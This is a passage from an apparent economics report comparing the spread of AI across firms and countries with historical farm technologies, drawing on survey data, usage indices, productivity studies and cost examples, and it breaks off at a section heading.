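Within the smallest class, firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to nine, at 23.3 percent against 21.1. The gap between large and small firms is narrow compared with the gap in farm machinery. The largest firms are less than twice as likely as the smallest to use AI, while large crop farms were almost eight times as likely as small ones to have automatic steering in 2023. A business can pay a monthly fee per user for a chatbot, so a small one has no large fixed cost to spread over its sales.

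Some of the remaining gap may come from how the survey counts AI use, because a large firm has more people and departments and so more chances to answer yes. If one in 50 workers used AI at firms of every size, and a firm counted as a user when anyone in it did, 10 percent of five-person firms and 64 percent of fifty-person firms would count. The actual difference between firms of those sizes is only a few points, so respondents evidently don't count, or don't know about, every employee who uses a chatbot. About a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI.

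AI use differs more between industries than between firm size classes. In the survey that ended on May 3, 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, as did 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, but only about 14 percent in retail. Transportation, construction and other industries built around physical work are also behind, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Differences within sectors are large too. Kent Applied found in the same census data that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

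### Why other surveys find far more

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report that 69 percent of firms used AI, on average, across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms in the same months was 18 percent.

The study's American data come from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, and comparing them with the census data helps explain the gap. All figures below are for the United States between November 2025 and January 2026.

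| What the figure measures | Source | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | Census | 18 |
| The same, weighted by employment | Census | 32 |
| Firms where workers use AI in their tasks | Census | 23 |
| The same, weighted by employment | Census | 41 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Real-Time Population Survey | 41 |
| Firms that use large language models, weighted by employment | Atlanta Fed | 54 |
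| Firms that use any AI, weighted by employment | Atlanta Fed | 78 |

Weighting the size classes in the earlier table by employment raises the adoption rate from about 23 percent to about 34 percent. A firm with 1,000 workers then counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. The weighted rate is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. It resembles the tractor's share of horsepower rather than the share of farms with a tractor.

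Allen attributes much of the difference between the surveys to weighting and to the mix of firms in each sample. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27 percent of the Atlanta Fed's respondents and 2 percent of the Census Bureau's. But weighting seems to explain only a small part of the difference. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting by employment raises the census figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Counting firms where workers use AI in their tasks raises it to 41 percent, which leaves a gap of 37 points.

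The rest of the gap must come from differences in who answers and what they count as AI use. Allen suggests that census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, because the Bureau designed it that way. Executives in the other survey reported separately on types of AI such as text generation, image creation and data processing with machine learning, and a list reminds people of uses they may not think of when answering a single yes-or-no question. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. But a chief executive probably knows more about a company's software than whoever fills in the census form, so the higher figure is not simply exaggeration.

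Other high figures come from narrower groups of firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes more than half of all businesses as paying for AI in September 2026, but the data cover only businesses that make payments through Ramp, a corporate card company. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9 percent of that sample. Payment records are reliable evidence that a firm bought AI, but they miss free tools and include unused subscriptions. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over a billion dollars in revenue.

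The census figure is the best available estimate of the share of American businesses that use AI. The Atlanta Fed's 78 percent is better read as an upper limit on the share of workers who could have access to AI through their employer.

### How much work people do with AI

Surveys of workers come closer to measuring depth of use. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant 2026) describes another Gallup study, which put weekly use at 28 percent. Roughly half of the employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year therefore use it less than once a week.

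Daily use has doubled in a little over a year, from 8 percent in a Gallup survey in the middle of 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a separate national survey of adults aged 18 to 64, the share of workers who used generative AI for their job rose from 31.0 percent in November 2024 to 40.7 percent in November 2025. The share who had used it every day in the previous week rose from 9.1 to 12 percent. Daily users were 29 percent of all users in both years, so the growth in daily use in this survey reflects more people using AI, with no clear sign that the typical user was using it more often.

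In the same survey, 45.2 percent of workers used generative AI for their job by May 2026, but it accounted for only 6.3 percent of all work hours (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). That is about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* averaged 1.5 hours a week a few months earlier, so the people who decide on a firm's AI spending may have less experience with AI than their staff.

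Workers estimated that AI saved 2.2 percent of work hours, but saved time adds to output only if someone uses it for more work. In Gallup's November report, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

Within firms, AI use is also narrow. The Census Bureau's supplementary questions covered 15 business functions, and 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of users), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent mentioned writing or editing and only 13 percent mentioned coding. About a tenth of the firms using AI said it had taken over something an employee used to do. Within that group, the share reporting that it had taken over a large number of tasks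 rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years.

### Trials and deep integration in large companies

Large companies have the highest adoption rates, but a company can answer yes on a survey when it has only a pilot project in one office. To distinguish pilots from wider use, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used the annual reports that large American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law prohibits materially false statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration. Yu and colleagues extracted the paragraphs about AI, had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5, and then checked results by hand.

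On a five-point scale, a company with no evidence of current AI use scores 1. A 2 means it is exploring AI, and a 3 means it uses AI in some products or processes without much emphasis on financial results. A 4 requires AI in production with explicit financial expectations, and a 5 requires AI embedded throughout the business. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4, up from a combined 5 percent in 2022. About 18 percent scored 1, and about 60 percent scored 2 or 3. Technology companies accounted for two-thirds of the deep integration.

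Yu and colleagues treat a score of 3 as pilot testing, but their scoring guide also allows a 3 for companies that have AI fully working in a particular product. Companies write annual reports for investors, and a retailer whose warehouses depend on AI may see no reason to say much about it. The 21 percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of large companies that present AI as financially important, but it probably underestimates the share that have put AI to serious use.

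### What firms change in order to use AI

Most firms that have adopted AI have done so without much complementary investment. In the census supplement, 64 percent of adopters said they had changed nothing about the business to use it. 15 percent had trained their staff, 15 percent had built new workflows, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills.

When firms reorganise to use AI, their measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve after the shape of the graph. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 95 units with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. If the new system then yields 110 units a year, the firm makes up the loss in six months, but researchers who stop measuring after the first year will conclude that the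 technology did harm.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for such a dip in American manufacturing. Their data run from 2012 to 2022 and cover AI such as machine vision and predictive maintenance, so the study offers little direct evidence about chatbots. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey plants about AI in 2021, when around 23 percent used any. They then combined the answers into an index of how widely each plant used it.

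McElheran and colleagues estimated the short-term effect in three ways, two of which show only associations. Comparing plants in 2021, they found that a plant one standard deviation higher on the AI index was 1.33 percent less productive, after adjusting for its size, equipment, management and other technology. Following about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a productivity loss of around 2 percent in firms that took up AI. The second method accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as a good location, but not for changes that happened at the same time as adoption. They also found that plants with lower productivity in earlier years were, if anything, more likely to use AI in 2021, so struggling plants may have turned to AI and kept struggling.

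The third method was meant to isolate the causal effect of AI use on productivity. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, and it assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The estimated productivity loss from AI use is 44 percent. McElheran and colleagues apply that figure only to the plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, and they do not present it as definitive proof of cause.

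The estimate is hard to accept even for those plants. The method divides the difference in productivity between the two groups by the difference in their AI use, which was only about 8 percent. If that means 0.08 of a standard deviation, a productivity gap of roughly 5 percent is enough to produce the whole estimate, and the two groups could easily differ by that much for some other reason. Several checks were consistent with the assumption. In small-batch workshops, for instance, expertise did not lead to more AI use and had no clear link to productivity. These checks support the direction of the effect more than its size.

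The upward part of the curve has weaker support. Firms that used AI by 2017 grew faster up to 2021 in sales, employment and output per worker. But that comparison includes only firms that survived, and some firms that did badly with AI may have closed. The study also lacks exact adoption dates, so it cannot measure how long the dip lasts.

Older plants lost the most. Again using the third method, McElheran and colleagues found that AI led plants at least 25 years old to drop established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers. They calculate that this could explain about half of those plants' losses. AI use was also associated with more unfinished stock and more robots, as one would expect if the factories were reorganising.

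Better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, matched about 7,500 British firms' answers on management in 2020 with their use of technology in 2023. They found that higher management scores predicted the use of AI more strongly than the use of cloud computing, robotics, or specialised software and equipment. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to use AI.

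Because Coyle and colleagues measured management first, AI use in 2023 cannot have caused the higher scores. A third factor could still explain both, such as an ambitious owner who sets clear targets and likes new technology. The survey first asked about technology in 2023, so it has no data on which firms were already using AI in 2020. Good management predicts adoption in this study, but a management course would not necessarily lead a firm to adopt AI.

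### Returns so far, and firms that stopped

Few firms report that AI has changed their employment or productivity. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90 percent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said the same of productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. Among Census respondents using AI, 95.7 percent reported no change in total employment, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease.

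These answers are executives' opinions about what AI caused, and a small effect is hard to see. If AI raises a firm's sales per employee by 1 percent while ordinary business conditions move that figure up or down by 5 percent, an honest executive will say AI made no difference. Iowa farmers had the same trouble telling whether a better harvest came from slightly better seed or a good summer. The answers are good evidence against large effects in most firms by January 2026, but they cannot rule out an average gain of about 1 percent.

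Limited use is a simpler explanation for the lack of visible gains than the dip in the J-curve. If a tool is used for 6 percent of working hours and saves a third of that time, it cannot raise output by much more than 2 percent. The dip could also hide gains, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason, since most adopters had changed nothing about their business and so had few reorganisation costs.

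Executives expect more from AI over the next three years, predicting on average that it will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. Yet the share of firms using AI is expected to rise only from 69 to 75 percent, so nearly all of the predicted gain would have to come from firms that already use it. Employees in the American survey, by contrast, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

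*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms using AI in more functions and tasks also perform better commercially. Among S&P 500 companies, profit margins follow a J-curve, dipping at first and ending higher for those with deep adoption, but Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. The links to better performance are correlations, and successful firms can better afford to experiment. Jones (2026) notes in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that workers who use AI report gains in speed and creativity but were already more likely to hold good jobs.

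Firms that gave up on AI are the least studied group. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 British survey, which had separate questions about testing a technology and using it.

| Percent of British firms, 2023 | AI | Cloud computing | Specialised software | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested but did not use | 9.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Used in processes or methods | 8.6 | 75.1 | 70.0 | 8.5 |

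More than half of the British firms that had tried AI were not using it when surveyed, compared with 7 percent for cloud computing and 23 percent for robotics. Some may still have been testing it, since ChatGPT had been out for only about a year. The proportion is close to that for hybrid maize in Busia, but nobody can tell from a single survey how many of the firms had quit for good.

The Census Bureau surveys the same businesses four or five times in a year, so its records could show how many AI users had stopped by the next round. The published share of firms using AI shows only the net change. If it rises from 17 percent one year to 25 percent the next, 8 percent of firms could have started and none stopped, or 14 percent could have started and 6 percent stopped.

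## AI across countries

ChatGPT became available in most of the world within months of its release in November 2022, whereas earlier technologies took decades to reach most countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies in transport, communications, computing, medicine, steel and electricity. The average country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. According to a draft of the study (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the lags shrank throughout the two centuries covered, so the change began long before computers.

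These lags are measured from invention, so they include years when nobody could buy the technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), an update with 31 technologies, dates the electric car to a 1973 prototype and therefore finds an average lag of 37 years. A lag for AI would depend just as much on the starting date.

### Late arrival and low intensity

A country may have few telephones because they arrived late or because people there still use them sparingly. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the two for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out their adjustments for income and for general conditions in each country, the curve they fitted is

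u(t) = a + gt + b ln(t − τ − D)

Here u is the logarithm of a technology's use relative to national income, τ is the year of its invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The constant a reflects intensity of use. Each country has its own a and D for each technology, while g and b are the same everywhere.

A gap in use caused by a late start shrinks over time, while one caused by less intensive use remains. Suppose b is 1 and one country adopts a technology in 1910 and another in 1940. In 1950 the late country has had it for 10 years and the early one for 40, so the late country's use is a quarter of the early one's. By 2000 it is two-thirds. If both had adopted in 1910 but the second used the technology half as intensively, its use would still be half the first's in 2000.

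The logarithm makes the curve bend sharply in the first years after adoption and then straighten. Comin and Mestieri could therefore use how much a country's curve was still bending to estimate when the country adopted the technology, and attribute the remaining gap to intensity. This works only if the curve bends in the same way everywhere, an assumption they could not reject for 94 percent of the country-technology pairs. They had to drop about a third of the pairs, mostly because the data did not cover the early bend.

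The average lag was 42 years. Their fitted trends imply these typical values.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries (years) | Lag elsewhere (years) | Intensity elsewhere (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55 |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 | 37 |
| 1980 | 11 | 14 | 25 |

New technologies now reach poorer countries almost as soon as rich ones, but the difference in how much countries use them has grown. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two changes together account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

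The trend in intensity is much less certain than the trend in lags. A technology's year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the data could also fit a single drop around 1860. Intensity also combines depth of use with the number of users, so a country scores low if its firms all use a technology a little, or if a few use it heavily and the rest never adopt it.

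Comin and colleagues found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year as late starters catch up. At that rate, the differences would halve in about 17 years. The remaining gap tends to be wider for newer technologies.

Fink and colleagues report that this divergence has reversed for technologies invented since 1990. They estimate that developing economies use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones, but their mobile figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. For the internet, developing economies reached only 44 percent of the advanced level. If AI follows the internet, it will be available almost everywhere long before countries use it equally.

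### Measures of AI use

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimates of AI use, measured as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release, and the world figure for 2025 comes from Hwang, a Korean technology reporter.

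| Period | World (%) | Global North (%) | Global South (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 |

The gap in AI use between the richer North and the poorer South grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, but use in the North stayed about 1.8 times as high as in the South. Whether AI use is diverging therefore depends on whether we compare the difference or the ratio. A six-month period includes more occasional users than a three-month one, so these figures may understate growth since 2025.

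The United States ranked 21st in the second quarter, at 33.0 percent. Singapore was at 64.3 percent, and Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50 percent. The United Arab Emirates had passed 70 percent in the first quarter.

Microsoft bases these estimates on activity from more than a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. The estimates depend heavily on these adjustments where most people go online only by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that some countries without enough data receive a regional average.

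The estimate for China may be far too low. THE Journal quotes a Microsoft figure of 15.4 percent, but the China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys households, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Their different methods and age ranges are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Anthropic measures how much people use its chatbot, Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2 percent of the use and 1 percent of the working-age people scores 2. In a sample of one million conversations, Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India.

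The index counts conversations, so heavy users raise a country's score, whereas Microsoft counts daily and occasional users equally. But the country scores cover only the Claude website and app, not businesses that connect Claude to their own software. They also leave out all use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Chinese models, so a low score may only mean that people prefer another product.

Richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic found that 1 percent more income per person goes with 0.7 percent more use per person, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use. The poorer country would use Claude about twice as much relative to its income. Comin and Mestieri also measure use relative to income, so Claude's uneven spread does not by itself show the kind of intensity gap they found.

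In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data and found that income does not explain differences in Claude use among middle-income countries. Income is therefore a poor guide to which of these countries will adopt AI first. The finding does not refute the worldwide pattern, because a correlation usually weakens when the countries compared have similar incomes.

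In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that AI use remained uneven between countries but was evening out between American states. If the trend between states continued, use per person would be equal across them in two to five years. The states share a main language, a currency and most laws, which suggests that differences in language, currency and law help keep use uneven between countries.

Government surveys provide better evidence about firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20.0 percent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The share ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42.0 percent in Denmark. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported 20.2 percent for 2025, up from 14.2 percent. These surveys count AI from any supplier, but they leave out the smallest firms and most of Africa and South Asia. The American census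 figures include firms with a single employee, so they are not directly comparable with these surveys.

### Wages and the price of AI

Firms in poor countries may have good reason to adopt AI later, even if they have equal access to it. Many new technologies replace labour with capital, and *Technology Diffusion* points out that wages differ enormously between countries while the cost of capital differs much less. American farmers gained more from tractors as wages rose, and by the same reasoning, firms in low-wage countries would gain less from technology that replaces labour.

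Suppose firms in two countries can buy the same AI at the same price, but an hour of work costs 30 dollars in one country and 2 dollars in the other. A subscription costs 20 dollars a month and saves a worker five hours. The firms can also have an AI agent do a one-hour task for 3 dollars in tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) plus ten minutes of a worker's time to check the result.

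| Dollars | Labour at $30 an hour | Labour at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours saved in a month | 150 | 10 |
| Subscription | 20 | 20 |
| **Net monthly gain** | **130** | **−10** |
| Worker does the task | 30 | 2 |
| Agent does the task and worker checks it | 8 | 3.33 |
| **Gain from using the agent** | **22** | **−1.33** |

The high-wage firm recovers the subscription cost if it saves 40 minutes of work a month, while the low-wage firm must save ten hours. The agent is worth using if the tokens cost less than 25 dollars in the high-wage country and less than about 1.67 dollars in the low-wage one.

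The low-wage firm's threshold is a fifteenth of the high-wage firm's. If the token price falls at a constant rate λ, it reaches the low-wage firm's threshold ln(15)/λ years after the high-wage firm's. The delay is about four years if the price halves every year, and a little over one year if it falls by 90% a year. Falling AI prices could therefore make wage-related delays much shorter than they were for tractors.

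AI companies can also charge less in poorer countries. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for 399 rupees a month, less than 5 dollars. At that price the low-wage firm in the example would gain from the subscription. Discounts like this are easier to offer for light chatbot use than for agents, because agents' long tasks use more computing power, which the seller must pay for.

The local wage is also a poor measure of AI's value when no local worker could do the job, or when the customers are abroad. A farmer with no agronomist nearby gains new advice rather than cheaper labour. Many programmers in India work for foreign clients, who pay far more than the average local wage. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

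The evidence that higher wages encourage AI use is mixed. Eurostat put the average hourly cost of labour in 2024 at about 50 euros in Denmark and 12.50 in Romania, and AI use is far more common among Danish firms. But the two countries also differ in skills and in the kinds of firms they have. Among rich countries, wages explain little. American workers earn more than French ones on average, for example, but Microsoft estimates that AI use is much higher in France.

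People in countries with little Claude use were also more likely than people elsewhere to hand over a whole task instead of working through it with Claude, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the kind of task. The wage argument alone would predict the opposite, since replacing a person's work saves less where wages are low. But early users in poor countries probably earn more than most people there, and a conversation doesn't show whether the AI replaced paid work.

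### Connectivity and skills

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists electricity, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles to AI adoption. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that 94 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, but only 23 percent in low-income countries did. The other 77 percent could not have used an online chatbot themselves. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home.

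Connectivity limits how many people can benefit from AI, much as irrigation limited how many could benefit from the new wheat and rice. But connectivity alone is not enough for widespread use. Nearly everyone in Japan can get online, yet Microsoft estimated that only 24.7 percent of working-age people there used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's figures can't be used to measure how much connectivity matters, because Microsoft calculates them partly from internet access.

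Skills are another complement. *Technology Diffusion* describes a study of computer imports from 1970 to 1990, in which a one-percentage-point increase in the share of people educated beyond primary school was associated with about 5 percent more imports. Discussing related research, Stokey notes that education may partly stand in for wages, because wages are also higher in better-educated countries. The same problem makes it hard to separate the effects of skills and wages on AI use.

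Using a chatbot takes less training than programming a computer did, but users still need to read well and recognise a wrong answer. In countries with little Claude use, that use is concentrated on coding, which suggests that skilled professionals adopt AI first and that many other workers have yet to find a use for it.

### Language

AI's poor performance in local languages is the closest equivalent to a lack of locally bred seed. Models learn mostly from text, and many languages have little of it online. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2025 that countries whose main languages are poorly represented in training data had about 20 percent fewer AI users than their income, internet access and population would predict. These countries may also differ in ways the estimate didn't account for, such as how much of their work involves writing.

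Adoption seems to rise when models improve in local languages. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) attributes some of Asia's recent growth to better AI in Asian languages. Hwang reports that 12 of the 15 fastest-growing markets were in Asia. In South Korea, use rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in one quarter. Microsoft also gives other reasons for the growth, so language may account for only part of it.

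Breeders had to develop corn separately for each climate, but an AI company can improve performance in dozens of languages with one new model. Adoption delays caused by poor language performance could therefore end in many countries at once. Local knowledge may take longer. A model can write fluent Swahili and still lack information about a district's land rules or which maize varieties the local shops sell. The World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt small, affordable models to local languages and tasks instead of building their own frontier models.

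### Bans and blocked services

Governments can keep people from using AI that works well in their country, as most of the EU did with genetically modified crops. So far Europe has not done this with chatbots. The EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, but Microsoft estimates that a considerably larger share of people use chatbots in Ireland and France than in the United States. The rules may still discourage firms from using AI in heavily regulated areas such as hiring, but an estimate of chatbot users would not show this.

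At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered restrictions on ChatGPT, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased. The ban was too short to show what a permanent one would do, but it was easy to evade, like Brazil's early ban on genetically modified soybeans.

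China has blocked ChatGPT and other foreign chatbots for years, but its own companies offer strong models, and a 2025 count found 515 million AI users there. A country can therefore block particular products and still adopt AI. Banning domestic models as well would reduce adoption much more.

Adoption is sometimes delayed because the seller refuses to serve a country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia, so some people there use them through connections that make them appear to be elsewhere. Such traffic probably explains why Seychelles has a far higher rate of Claude use than comparable countries in Anthropic's data. This kind of delay ends when the seller changes its policy or a competitor offers something as good, and better translation or higher local wages would not end it. Users in blocked countries can already download capable Chinese models and run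 them on their own computers.

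## Which farm findings hold for AI

The main farm cases differ in what farmers had to buy, what else they had to change, and what held them back. A farmer who wanted hybrid corn bought a bag of seed, while one who wanted a tractor usually also bought some new implements and often more land.

| Technology | What farmers bought | What had to change around it | 10-90 time (years) | Main cause of delay | Main cause of regional lag |
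|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, United States | Seed every spring | Little at first | 4–12 in single states | Small gain from early seed when corn was cheap | No locally bred seed |
| Reaper | Machine | Larger grain fields, or sharing | Not known | Poor early machines, small fields | Less grain per farm |
| Tractor | Machine and implements | More land, fewer horses | About 33 | Weak early models, cheap labour | Models that could not cultivate corn; sharecropping in the South |
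| High-yield wheat and rice | Seed and fertilizer | Irrigation, new growing methods | Not known | Lack of water and fertilizer | Varieties unsuited to Africa |
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, United States | Seed and weedkiller | Almost nothing | 8 | Little delay | Law and consumer opposition in Europe |
| Hybrid maize and fertilizer, Kenya | Seed and fertilizer every season | Savings kept until planting | Never completed | Low net gain on many farms | Distance from shops |
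| Satellite guidance | Steering system | Almost nothing | 17–20 on corn | Cost per acre on small farms | Not known |
| Variable-rate fertilizer | Equipment or a service | Soil samples, maps, advice | Stalled at about half of acres | Doubtful gain | Not known |

Technologies that required little change to the rest of the farm usually spread fastest. Satellite guidance is an exception. It required almost no other changes, but its high fixed cost kept small farms from buying it.

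AI resembles different technologies in the table depending on how a firm uses it. A chatbot that helps an employee write letters is cheap and leaves the firm as it was, much like a new seed. AI agents that take over most of a process, such as handling insurance claims, are closer to the tractor, because the firm has to change its data, checks and jobs to suit them.

### Profit sets the speed and order

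Griliches found that farmers switched sooner and faster where they gained more. The order in which firms have adopted AI fits this fairly well, with office industries leading and physical ones trailing. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, working for OpenAI, found a similar pattern among American public companies. They compared companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with companies that had not. A company with 2.7 times the revenue per employee was 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to buy it, a sizeable difference given that only about 3 percent of companies in the data did. Companies with a lot of buildings and machinery per employee were generally less likely to buy it.

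Revenue per employee is only a stand-in for what a company would gain from AI. Griliches had yield tests that measured the advantage of hybrid seed in each area, but no equivalent test exists for firms.

The farm findings on the speed of adoption fit AI less well, because many companies have bought AI without seeing a profit from it. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as writing that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. Slok's evidence is that these companies' revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat, which does not rule out a gain of 1 or 2 percent. By contrast, almost no farmers bought early hybrid seed in 1932, when it also failed to pay.

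One likely reason for the difference is that a company can try a chatbot for very little money and cancel it later. Another is pressure from boards of directors, who want results from AI. According to a recruiter Peck interviewed, chief executives under this pressure have begun to push out other executives who don't deliver those results. The finding holds in part, since expected gains explain much of the order of adoption, but measured profits do not explain its speed.

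### Complements delay the gains

Software companies provide the clearest test of this finding. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using records of their code, tasks and meetings. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, raised the amount of code written by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure. Chen and Stratton found no detectable increase in the number of finished tasks and could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviewers took longer to check the code and asked for more revisions.

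Suppose a new software feature takes ten hours of work: four to write the code, two to review it, and four to plan, test and release it. If AI makes writing the code 30 percent faster, that step takes 3.1 hours, the total falls to 9.1 hours, and output rises by 10 percent. If the review then takes half an hour longer, output rises by only about 4 percent.

The telephone industry had a similar problem on a larger scale, as Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (2024). Inventors developed automatic switchboards in the 1880s, but the number of human operators kept growing until the 1930s, when it reached about 180,000. Nearly everything else AT&T did depended on how operators connected calls, so the company had to adapt the rest of its business before it could replace them. The last hand-operated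 American switchboard closed in 1991.

Companies that had already invested in their organisation are more likely to adopt AI. Chatterji and colleagues added up each company's past spending on sales, management and administration, and used the total per employee as a rough measure of organisational capability. Companies that scored higher on this measure in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise later. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, the link was half as strong and could have been due to chance.

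The more valuable uses of AI also seem to require more change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, where people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic sells Claude, and its customers aren't typical firms. Among large listed companies, though, Yu and colleagues found that those in the early stages of adopting AI were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than those without it, while those that had built it deeply into their business were about 6 percent more profitable.

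Some gains from AI don't require a firm to change how it works. When a company gave its call-centre workers an AI assistant, they resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled resolved 34 percent more. Rinehart cites this result, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026). The finding about complements holds for AI, but mainly for the larger gains that do require such changes.

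### Narrow scope limits early spread

The Corn Belt lagged in buying tractors until one became available that could cultivate corn. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limit on who can use it, at least in an office. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text, and many used ChatGPT for research, planning, legal work or finance. Six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, the users included engineers, executives, accountants and salespeople.

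AI's scope looks much narrower when measured by how much of one job it can do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes meeting a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI company could train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the job includes many other small tasks like it. A firm whose AI can do 60 percent of a job still needs someone for the rest, just as an Iowa farmer with an early tractor still needed most of his horses.

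The finding that narrow scope limits adoption holds in part for AI. In office work, narrow scope limits how deeply people use AI much more than how many use it, but in construction and other physical industries it probably limits both. Corn farmers had to buy a new tractor to get one that could cultivate corn, while chatbot users often get a better model through their existing subscription, so the scope of AI can widen for all of its users within days.

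### Local adaptation delays the periphery

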